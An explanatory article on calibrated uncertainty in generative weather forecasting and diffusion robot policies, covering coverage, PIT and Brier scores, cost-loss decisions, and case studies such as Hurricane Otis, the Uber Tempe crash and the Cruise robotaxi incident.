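# Calibrated uncertainty in generative weather forecasting and robot control

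## Generative forecasts, robot policies and the meaning of calibration

A generative predictor is a machine-learning model that draws samples of possible outcomes instead of giving a single answer. The methods behind image generators now also produce weather forecasts and robot movements. A generative weather model can produce fifty different forecasts for next week, and a generative robot model produces a short sequence of movements that may differ each time it runs. People use the differences between samples as a measure of uncertainty. Whether this is safe depends on calibration, which means that stated probabilities match long-run frequencies. For example, about 30% of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen.

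### Samples of weather and samples of movement

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that forecasts the global weather 15 days ahead in steps of 12 hours. Given the current state of the atmosphere and the state 12 hours earlier, the model refines random noise into a plausible change in the weather. Adding that change to the current state gives the next one, and thirty such steps reach day 15. Each run uses fresh noise, so fifty runs give fifty different forecasts. Meteorologists call such a set an ensemble and each forecast a member. For Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, the predicted storm tracks scatter widely in forecasts started seven days before landfall but nearly coincide in those started one day before.

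A robot policy is the model that turns what a robot observes into its next actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains policies on human demonstrations. The model takes the latest camera images, starts with a movement sequence made of random numbers, and removes noise step by step until the sequence is usable. The robot carries out part of the sequence, takes new images and plans again. In one test, the robot has to push a T-shaped block and can go round it on the left or the right. When the model samples the next second or so of movement several times from the same starting position, some samples go left and others go right, but the robot keeps to one side within each attempt.

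A sample from a weather model describes what the atmosphere may do, and forecasters can later compare it with the observed weather. A sample from a robot model is a candidate for the robot's own movement, and often several candidates are equally good, so there is no single correct movement to compare it with. Testing whether a robot model is calibrated therefore requires first choosing an event that may or may not happen, such as the robot completing its task.

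### Why one answer was not enough

Developers usually train a single-answer model to minimise squared error, and the answer with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes. That average may be impossible. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, so that the wind there will blow at 20 metres per second from either the west or the east. The average wind is zero, but the town will not be calm in either case. Price and colleagues found this weakness in GraphCast, an earlier single-answer model. Its maps grew blurrier the further ahead it forecast, and its wind speeds were much too low.

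A robot that averages two safe paths around a block, one to the left and one to the right, can hit the block. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) lists unsafe behaviour as one result of such averaging. A survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), likewise attributes the adoption of generative policies to the variety in human demonstrations.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the measured starting state grow into large differences later, and a range of futures remains possible even with an excellent model. Weather services therefore ran ensembles of physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere, well before machine learning came into use. The ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has 50 members with slightly altered starting conditions. The first machine-learning models were a step back in this respect because most of them gave only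 single values (Lerch, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather prediction*).

The range matters because people act on it. Price and colleagues give the example of a city where staging relief supplies before a heatwave costs a twentieth of what the city would lose if unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heatwave exceeds 5%. If three of fifty ensemble members show dangerous heat, the forecast chance is 6% and the city should act, even though the average of the fifty may look like an ordinary summer day. This rule works only if heatwaves occur about 6% of the time when the forecast chance is 6%.

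### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are, which anyone can measure before the outcome is known. Forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

A 90% prediction interval for temperature is a range that should contain the actual temperature nine times in ten. If 100 forecasts each give such an interval and the temperature lands outside it 20 times, coverage, the share of outcomes inside the intervals, is 80%. The forecasts are overconfident because their intervals are too narrow for the errors. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a calibrated forecaster misses about 10 times in 100 and, if the misses are independent, would miss 20 or more times in only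 about one such trial in 500. Thirteen misses would be weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster has that many or more in about one trial in five. If the errors follow a bell curve, the central 80% lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean and the central 90% within 1.64, so every interval would need to be about 28% wider to reach 90% coverage.

In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) builds formal tests on this kind of count. He argues that a safety test should reject a model only if its intervals are too narrow. A robot near a cliff may drive over the edge if it underestimates its uncertainty, but if it overestimates it, the robot just stays further back than it needs to. The argument fits robots better than weather warnings, because a forecast that is too wide can lead to a needless evacuation.

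Overall coverage also doesn't show where the misses fall. Suppose 90 of the 100 forecasts are for ordinary days, with 2 misses, and 10 are for heatwaves, with 8 misses. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but the heatwave intervals fail four times in five. Valentin describes a closely related case as the worst for safety. In that case, the intervals are too narrow just where the model's reported uncertainty is low, and intervals that are too wide elsewhere cancel out the error in the overall figure.

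Coverage at 90% tests a forecast at only one level, whereas the probability integral transform (PIT) tests the whole distribution by recording where each outcome falls in it. If a forecast puts 70% of its probability below 18 °C and the temperature turns out to be 18 °C, the PIT value is 0.7. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecaster is overconfident, a histogram of the values is U-shaped because too many outcomes land in the tails. Intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a consistent bias produces a slope.

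One can check an ensemble's calibration by counting how many members lie below each outcome and plotting the counts as a histogram. Fifty members give 51 possible counts, each equally likely if the ensemble is perfect, so about 4% of outcomes should still fall outside the ensemble's range. Price and colleagues found mostly flat histograms for GenCast, but U-shaped ones for an ensemble they made by perturbing GraphCast's inputs.

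### What calibration leaves out

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone judge which days are more likely to be wet. Meteorologists call the long-run record climatology and use it as the baseline that a forecast has to beat. Coverage and PIT checks can't be used to distinguish a climatological forecaster from a good one. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts by Gneiting and colleagues, an ideal forecaster and a climatological one both produced flat PIT histograms, although the climatological intervals were about 41% wider. A third forecaster, who chose at random among three faulty methods, also produced a nearly flat histogram.

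Telling them apart requires a measure that also accounts for sharpness. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. The table applies it to three invented forecasters over the same 100 days.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days on which it rained | Average Brier score |
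|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 30% on all 100 days | 30 | 0.21 |
| Informed and calibrated | 90% on 20 days, 15% on 80 days | 18 of the 20, 12 of the 80 | 0.12 |
| Informed and overconfident | 100% on 20 days, 0% on 80 days | 18 of the 20, 12 of the 80 | 0.14 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best score, on average, by stating what they truly believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and announces p, the expected score is

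q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. Without the squares this fails: under the plain gap between probability and outcome, someone who believes in a 30% chance does best by announcing 0%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to forecasts of a number, such as a temperature.

The overconfident forecaster in the bottom row of the table still scores much better than the long-term average, because the score rewards information as well as calibration. A model can therefore win a comparison on average score and still be overconfident.

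Checks on one quantity at a time also miss how quantities move together. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a generative model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead, with 500 samples per forecast. At each gauge the samples beat random draws from the historical record, but at every lead time they were worse than those draws at capturing how the gauges rose and fell together. The historical record would therefore be a better guide to whether two cities will flood in the same week. The network was small, so the result may not carry over to a global model like GenCast. A robot's movement can likewise be plausible at every instant and still switch from left to right halfway round the block. Chi and colleagues generate the whole sequence of actions at once partly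 to avoid this.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the outcome itself. If demonstrators sometimes went left and sometimes right, more demonstrations will not make the choice predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more relevant data reduces it. The distinction depends on what one holds fixed. Much of the uncertainty in a weather forecast comes from not knowing the exact state of today's atmosphere, but for a model that always receives equally imperfect observations, that uncertainty is effectively aleatoric.

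Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, write the split out for diffusion models, the noise-removing kind to which both GenCast and Diffusion Policy belong. For a single number x it reads

Var(x) = E_θ[Var(x | θ)] + Var_θ(E[x | θ]),

where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ranges over all the settings that remain plausible given the data. The spread inside a typical model, E_θ[Var(x | θ)], is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between the averages of different models, Var_θ(E[x | θ]), is the epistemic part.

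Suppose two models fit the past equally well, but for tomorrow one predicts 15 °C and the other 25 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The spread within each model contributes 1 to the total variance, and the disagreement between them contributes 25. Drawing more samples from only one of the models will not reveal the variance that comes from their disagreement.

The central difficulty with inferring uncertainty from a diffusion model's samples is that their spread can be misleading out of distribution, in conditions unlike the training data. During training, the model receives real examples with added noise and is penalized for errors in estimating that noise. Because all the penalties come from situations in the data, the model's samples come to reproduce the variability found there, but nothing forces them to spread out where data are missing. In those conditions, the samples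 may vary widely, or they may agree closely on something wrong.

A robot policy's sampled actions do sometimes vary more on unfamiliar tasks. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studied SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs 50 actions at a time. The study used ten simulated household tasks, seven of which at first had no demonstrations. The sampled actions varied more on those seven, and a measure of their scatter tracked the number of demonstrations with a rank correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation for scatter fell to 0.21, while the correlation for a measure of disagreement between two separately trained policies was still 0.82. Keller and colleagues regard the link between scatter and missing data as indirect,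 and the drop in correlation supports this view.

Samples can even understate the variety in the training data. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a standard diffusion policy that produced the same movement in all ten samples, although several movements were valid. Ten matching samples therefore do not prove that only one movement is possible. Such collapse is evidently not universal, since Chi and colleagues saw their policy go both ways round the block.

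### Three signals that a user may want

A grid operator who must decide how much reserve power to buy wants a calibrated probability that the wind will drop. Testing whether the probability is calibrated requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the record. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors, has the same limit.

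When a heatwave may exceed any in the archive, a forecaster also needs an extrapolation signal, an output that indicates the model is working outside its training conditions. Keller and colleagues compute one for a robot policy by measuring how close the policy's numerical representation of the current observation is to those of its training demonstrations. The score nears 1 when no demonstration is close. It is not a probability, because the calculation uses no data on success or failure. Engineers use an operational design domain (ODD), a written list of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, for a similar purpose.

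Someone standing next to a robot arm mostly wants to know whether it is about to fail, for example by dropping a glass, and unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to failure. Keller and colleagues altered the robot's camera images, instructions and surroundings. Changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but mild image noise raised the score for the wrist camera without any observed loss of success. Among the changes that one of their scores detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Changes to the scene that the same score detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

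*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared failure alarms on five robot tasks. One alarm, which reacted only to unfamiliar observations, went off in 76% of the successful runs. Variation among the sampled movements isn't a reliable sign of failure either, because a robot that may pick up any of three objects first will produce very different samples and can succeed with every one of them.

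## How overconfident predictions lead to harm

A wrong probability does harm only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of flooding when the real chance is 80%. A town that would put out sandbags at either probability is not harmed by the error. If the forecaster had said 3%, the same town might not have put them out. The harm from an overconfident prediction therefore depends on the probability at which its user would act.

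### When protection is worth its price

Meteorologists describe such choices with the cost-loss model. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and an unprotected user loses L if it does. If the event has probability p, the expected expense is C with protection and pL without it. Protection is cheaper on average when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson apply the rule to the ECMWF ensemble. If protection costs a tenth of the possible loss, users should protect themselves whenever the ensemble gives the event a probability above 10%.

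Suppose a fruit grower can pay 10 to protect a crop from frost, and would lose 100 if frost struck without protection. Protection is worth paying for when the chance of frost is above 10%. On a certain kind of night the true chance is 20%, but an overconfident model predicts 5%, so the grower does nothing. The expected loss is then 20, whereas protection would have cost 10.

One can check this against a record of many nights with a formula for average expense from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. The formula adds C for each hit or false alarm and L for each miss, then divides the sum by the number of forecasts. Over 100 such nights, a grower who always protects has 20 hits and 80 false alarms and spends 1,000 in total, while a grower who trusts the model has 20 misses and loses 2,000.

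If the model had given 12%, it would still have been overconfident, but the grower would have protected the crop and the error would have cost nothing. An error costs money only if the stated and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss from frost. The extra expected cost is then |qL − C|, where q is the true probability. If the model states 20% when the true probability is 5%, the grower pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. At worst, needless protection wastes 10, while missing a certain frost costs an extra 90. Understating the risk is therefore the more expensive error when protection is cheap compared with the loss, but overstating it is worse when protection costs nearly as much as the loss.

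A city that can prepare for snow with $4,000 of overtime, and would otherwise lose $1 million, should act at a probability of only 0.4%. Counting how many members of a 50-member ensemble predict snow cannot give that figure, because one member is already 2%. A single forecast is even cruder, because its user can only treat the event as certain or impossible. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compared single forecasts with ensembles on a measure of pressure high in the atmosphere, divided into ten ranges that were equally likely in the long-run record. Even 24 hours ahead, the ensemble was worth more to all users except those whose possible loss was roughly two to five times the cost of protection.

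Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, concedes that the model has obvious limitations. Protection rarely prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction f, the threshold rises to C/(fL), so a grower whose heaters save half the crop should wait until the risk reaches 20%. The rule also minimises average expense over many decisions, so someone whom a single loss would ruin has good reason to act earlier.

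### Safety margins that are too thin

A robot's planner usually allows for uncertainty about an obstacle's position by keeping a wider distance from it. Suppose a mobile robot has to pass a person, and its planner must keep the chance of touching them to at most 1%. The robot's estimate of the person's position has a stated standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If errors follow a bell curve, the person will be more than 2.33 standard deviations closer to the robot than estimated only 1% of the time, so the planner keeps a margin of 0.23 metres.

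Suppose the real standard deviation is 0.2 metres. The same margin then covers only 1.16 standard deviations, and the chance of a collision on each pass is about 12%. If the errors are independent from one pass to the next, the robot has a 73% chance of at least one collision in ten passes, whereas the planner was designed for a chance of just under 10%.

The problem remains with a stricter target. The table repeats the calculation for three targets, each with a stated error of 0.1 metres and a real error of 0.2 metres.

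| Collision risk the planner aims for | Margin it keeps | Actual collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 m | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.31 m | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.37 m | 3% |

The actual risk falls as the target tightens, but far more slowly than the target itself. At the strictest setting, the actual risk is about 300 times the target, so an engineer who looks only at the target would underestimate the risk by the largest factor for the robot that looks safest. Real position errors often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, which makes the gap larger.

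### The price of too much caution

If the planner instead overestimates its error as 0.2 metres when the real error is 0.1, it keeps 0.47 metres clear on each side. A robot 0.6 metres wide then needs an opening of 1.53 metres, although 1.07 metres would be enough for the same safety target. It will stop in front of many corridors that it could safely use. Staff who have to restart it several times a shift may be tempted to switch off the check that stops it.

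Calibrated forecasts also produce false alarms. The fruit grower who protects the crop when the true risk of frost is 20% does so needlessly on four nights in five, but this is still the cheaper policy. Frequent false alarms alone are therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

But people who have had several false alarms may stop responding to warnings. If only a fraction a of those warned take protective action, the expected expense per person is aC + (1 − a)pL. With the grower's figures and a true risk of 20%, the expense is 20 without a warning, 15 if half of those warned respond, and 10 if they all do, so halving the response halves the benefit. If each false alarm reduces later responses, a weather service may do better to warn only when the probability is somewhat above C/L.

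*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes this loss of trust, along with compounding losses, in a cost-loss calculation for cities. It uses the method to compare ECMWF's physics-based and data-driven systems. The estimated value of the forecasts depended heavily on the assumptions about compounding. Forecast systems may therefore rank differently by average score than by usefulness to a particular city.

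### A single crest figure at Grand Forks

In April 1997, the Red River of the North flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. In March, the river was expected to crest, or reach its highest level, at 49 feet. The US Army Corps of Engineers recommended building dikes to 52 feet, three feet above the expected crest.

The safety of a three-foot margin depends on the usual size of the forecast error. In a hypothetical example, if the errors had a standard deviation of 1 foot, the river would have about a 0.1% chance of topping the dikes. If the standard deviation were 3 feet, the chance would be about 16%. A reader who sees only "49 feet" cannot tell which case applies.

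On 14 April, with the river at East Grand Forks at 43.7 feet, forecasters predicted a crest of 50.0 feet, according to the National Weather Service's timeline. They repeated that figure twice the next day and once on the morning of the 16th. Each time they gave a range of dates for the crest but only one height. On the evening of the 15th, measurements indicated that ice was lifting the river 1.44 feet above the height given by the standard conversion from flow. The conversion was no longer reliable, but forecasters did not change the predicted height the next morning.

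Forecasters then raised the figure in steps of half a foot to a foot, reaching 54 feet on the evening of 18 April. In its assessment of the flood, the National Weather Service acknowledged that this "stair-stepping" influenced decisions. The river at Grand Forks rose more than 5 feet above the record set in 1979. The agency put the damage around the two towns at $3.6 billion and attributed no deaths directly to the flooding.

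By the morning of 16 April, the Corps had alerted its construction staff to raise the levees to 54 feet, four feet above the predicted crest. Most residents made no such allowance. The federal emergency agency had urged them to buy flood insurance, but only about a thousand of 52,000 did. Researchers at the University of North Dakota later found that over 90% of residents had known about the insurance. Most went without it because they believed the forecast crest was too low to flood them. In cost-loss terms, they treated the chance of a flood as zero, so no premium was worth paying.

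Overconfidence was a cause here, but mainly in how people read the forecast. It gave a single height with no stated error, so readers had to supply their own margin. This does not show that the forecasters themselves believed the figure was exact. Ten years later, Edward Johnson, the weather service's director of strategic planning, described the flood as a case study in estimating and communicating uncertainty. In *Lessons from the flood* (MPR News, 2007), he said forecasters now stressed uncertainty more strongly.

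### Agreement among the models before Hurricane Otis

Hurricane Otis struck Acapulco, Mexico, on 25 October 2023 with winds of 165 miles per hour. About 24 hours earlier, the US National Hurricane Center had expected it to arrive as a tropical storm with winds of 70 miles per hour. The Royal Meteorological Society points out in *Otis teaches a terrifying lesson in rapid hurricane intensification* that the destructive potential of wind grows with the cube of its speed, so the storm had about 13 times the destructive potential that forecasters had expected.

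*Hurricane Otis* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024) is the hurricane center's review of the forecasts for the storm. Otis's peak winds increased by 90 knots (about 104 miles per hour) in 21 hours. Only Hurricane Patricia in 2015 had strengthened faster in the eastern Pacific record. The official wind forecasts made 48 hours ahead were off by an average of 52 knots, compared with a five-year average of 13. Nearly all the computer models did worse than the official forecast.

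Forecasters also had statistical tools that estimated the probability of rapid strengthening, but less than 24 hours before the peak, none indicated that it was likely. Otis then exceeded every strengthening threshold for which the tools had given a probability. Part of the problem was the estimate of the storm's initial strength. On the afternoon of 24 October (UTC), satellite-based estimates put the winds at 60 to 90 knots, while aircraft measurements pointed to about 100. By the time forecasters had the aircraft data, the rapid strengthening was well under way.

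Mexican authorities issued a hurricane watch for Acapulco 33 hours before tropical-storm winds reached the area and a hurricane warning 21 hours before. Residents knew that a hurricane might come, but not that it would be a category 5, the strongest class. Mike Brennan, the director of the hurricane center, told Axios in *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023) that this made a big difference to the impacts. Reinhart and Reinhart report at least 52 deaths, 32 people still missing at the time of writing, and damage estimates of $12 billion to $16 billion. Many of the deaths apparently occurred in or near Acapulco Bay, where the storm wrecked or sank hundreds of small boats. No one knows how many of these people would have survived with a better forecast.

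The agreement among the models is better evidence of overconfidence than the low probabilities of rapid strengthening, because one storm cannot show whether the tools that gave those probabilities were calibrated. No model had predicted anything like the real storm. Bryan Norcross, a hurricane specialist interviewed for FOX Weather's *How did Hurricane Otis' record intensification catch advanced forecast models by surprise?*, stressed that forecasters had not chosen a forecast between strong and weak predictions. Anyone who used the spread between the models to measure uncertainty would have found little reason to prepare for a category 5 hurricane.

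Forecast models can agree because they share an error about a storm's surroundings, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Early forecasts of Hurricane Otis, for example, predicted more wind shear than the storm encountered. Wind shear is a change in wind with height, and it tends to tear storms apart.

### A pedestrian whom the software kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software predicted in the last seconds before the crash.

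| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
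| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its recorded movements. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those recorded movements, so it kept treating a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

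The NTSB's table gives a type and a path for each moment but no probability. The repeated changes of type were a sign of doubt, but the software planned as if its latest classification were certain and kept the car at about 44 miles per hour. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, so braking then could have stopped it in time.

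Fear of false alarms then made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist, so they had the software delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not alert the operator until the delay ended, with 0.2 seconds left. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard once a collision had become unavoidable, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

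The engineers had relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. In simulations by the manufacturer, Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

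Overconfidence clearly contributed to the crash, in the sense that the software allowed too little for error and so did the company in trusting its operator. But nobody can tell from these records whether the software's probabilities were miscalibrated, because the NTSB's reconstruction doesn't include any. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its assigned type changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only soften a collision.

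### Two predictions by a Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed two reports on the crash with a California regulator, one by a law firm and one by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024) re-examined both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

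A machine-learning model first predicted that the pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi would be out of the way in time. The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. She reached the next lane, as predicted, but stopped there because of oncoming traffic. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car now showed a possible collision, but the software did not account for how such a collision would affect the taxi. When the other car hit her, the software was still predicting that both would stay out of the taxi's way.

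Koopman concludes that high confidence in a prediction of what a pedestrian intends can be a risky reason to speed up. A slower taxi would have had more time to react. Exponent judged that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The software could still have prevented contact by requesting the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, but it sent the command about half a second later.

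The second prediction did more obvious damage. After the collision, the software wrongly classified it as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then drove on with the woman underneath, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped only when the wheels' unequal rotation suggested a fault. One of the cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the software rejected the spot because a lane edge was marked wrongly on the map.

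Cruise's engineers allowed for doubt about what the taxi had hit by having the software treat every struck object other than a vehicle as a person, but they made no comparable allowance for doubt about where on the taxi the impact had occurred. Even a modest chance of a frontal impact would have justified waiting, because a short wait does little harm and dragging a person can kill them. With invented figures, if the harm from a needless wait is 1 and the harm from dragging someone is 10,000, the cost-loss threshold is 0.01%. Staff in a remote assistance centre connected to the taxi within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over.

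Neither Exponent's published report, which is partly redacted, nor Koopman gives a probability for either prediction, so the case against the software rests on what the taxi did. That case is strong for the dragging, because Exponent itself accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permits partly for a reason unrelated to prediction, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Koopman considers the handling of the disclosure, rather than the crash, the main reason operations had to stop. Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce.

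### Cars that wait for permission

Cruise's taxis had earlier blocked traffic and interfered with emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded taxis may have encouraged the design that made them pull over immediately. Excessive caution can thus create pressure to take dangerous shortcuts, much as it did with the Tempe software.

Caution can cause trouble on its own, as it did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars reportedly sent remote staff requests for confirmation at traffic lights that had gone dark, and there were too few staff to answer them all.

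Asking a person for help is a sensible way for a car to handle an unusual junction, but it fails when the same unusual condition affects a whole fleet at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, each normally asks for help once every ten hours. If each request takes 30 seconds, one person can handle the resulting 50 requests an hour. In a blackout, each car might ask every five minutes, and the fleet's 6,000 requests an hour would need 50 people. Staffing based on average demand would not cover this surge.

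### What is known about generative models

None of these incidents is a documented failure of a generative predictor. The Red River forecasters used a model of snowmelt and runoff, and the guidance for Otis that Reinhart and Reinhart review came from physics-based and statistical models. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its assumed goal and past movement. Cruise's predictor comes closest, since Exponent describes it as an "end-to-end deep learning-based" model that generates trajectories for the objects around the car, but Exponent does not say that it samples possible futures. The remotely assisted Waymo cars are an example of too many requests for help, whatever models they used.

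There also appears to be no public investigation from 2025 or 2026 that traces a death, an injury or a large financial loss to an overconfident generative weather model or robot policy. This is only weak evidence of safety, because such models have been in practical use for a short time and even the detailed investigations above contain few or no stated probabilities. An investigator could test for overconfidence only if the operator had stored the model's samples from before the accident.

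The same mechanisms could still operate in generative models. In a hypothetical case, a city relies on one generative ensemble during a storm like Otis. The fifty members come from the same trained network, so they share any gaps in what it learned about rapid strengthening. If the real chance of a category 5 hurricane is 10% but no member predicts one, the ensemble's estimate is 0%, and a city that should prepare once the chance reaches 5% does nothing. The size of such models' errors in record-breaking weather has to be measured, but a city would face this risk even if the model scored well on average.

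A hypothetical robot accident could follow the pattern of the Cruise case. A robot arm is moving a pan when someone reaches across the table in a way that no demonstration contained, and all ten sampled movements pass through the space where the person's hand is about to be. If the controller treats this agreement as confidence and moves at full speed, it repeats the error of a car accelerating because the road is predicted to be clear. A controller with a separate alarm for unfamiliar scenes could slow down instead, though it would also stop for some harmless ones.

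## How generative weather models produce a range of forecasts

The forecasts in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble differ because ECMWF alters their starting conditions and adds random terms to the model's physics. Generative weather models feed random numbers into a neural network, and training determines how much those numbers change the forecast. The range of forecasts from a single network can reflect how hard the weather is to predict, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the network itself is wrong.

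### Altered starting conditions and random physics

A forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that combines new observations with an earlier short forecast. ECMWF repeats the analysis with slightly different inputs, and the results differ most where the observations leave the most uncertainty. It then adds singular vectors, small disturbances chosen because they grow quickly. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods and the random terms that represent uncertainty in the forecast model.

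These differences then grow. If two members start 0.1 degrees apart and the gap doubles every two days, they are 3.2 degrees apart after ten days. In a more stable weather pattern the gap grows more slowly and the ensemble stays narrow, so the spread changes from day to day.

The random terms cover processes that the model's builders know they represent crudely, such as clouds smaller than a grid cell, but not errors that nobody thought to vary. If the equations make mountain valleys too warm on clear nights, all fifty members will be too warm there.

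An alternative that takes little computation is to alter the inputs of a machine-learning model that gives a single forecast. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three such models and four kinds of disturbance, with 50 members in each ensemble. Simple random noise worked about as well as disturbances designed to grow quickly, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of disturbance. None of these ensembles matched the probabilistic skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble or of a model trained to produce ensembles. One likely reason is that training on squared error smooths the forecasts, which makes the members more alike.

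### GenCast: noise refined into weather

Price and colleagues trained GenCast to recover real 12-hour changes in the weather from noisy versions of those changes and the two preceding weather states. When forecasting, GenCast starts each step from fresh noise.

If the two preceding states nearly determine the next one, almost any initial noise leads to the same weather. If a storm may or may not form, some noise patterns lead to a storm and others don't. Ideally, the share of noise patterns that lead to a storm matches how often storms formed in similar situations in the training archive, ERA5, which is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.

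Price and colleagues trained the model only on single steps, so training was not a direct test of the spread among its forecasts at day 10. That spread is realistic only if the uncertainty from twenty short steps combines correctly. In their tests, they also gave the members slightly different starting conditions, taken from the set of analyses that accompanies ERA5.

### AIFS ENS: two forecasts and one score

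GenCast must run its network many times for each forecast step, while AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, runs its network once per six-hour step. AIFS ENS draws random numbers at every point of an internal grid, and a small additional network uses them to adjust the signals in each processing layer. Different random numbers produce different forecasts from the same starting state.

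Nothing about the random numbers themselves makes these differences realistic. If developers trained the network on squared error, it would do best by ignoring them and predicting the average. ECMWF instead has the network make two forecasts of each training case and scores the pair with a version of the CRPS, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (2025). For M members x₁ to x_M and an outcome y, the fair CRPS is

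fCRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The score is the members' average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from one another. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 24 °C and three members predicted 18, 20 and 25 °C. They miss by 6, 4 and 1, an average of 11/3. Their predictions differ from one another by 2, 5 and 7, and half the average difference is 7/3. The score is therefore 11/3 − 7/3 = 4/3, or about 1.33.

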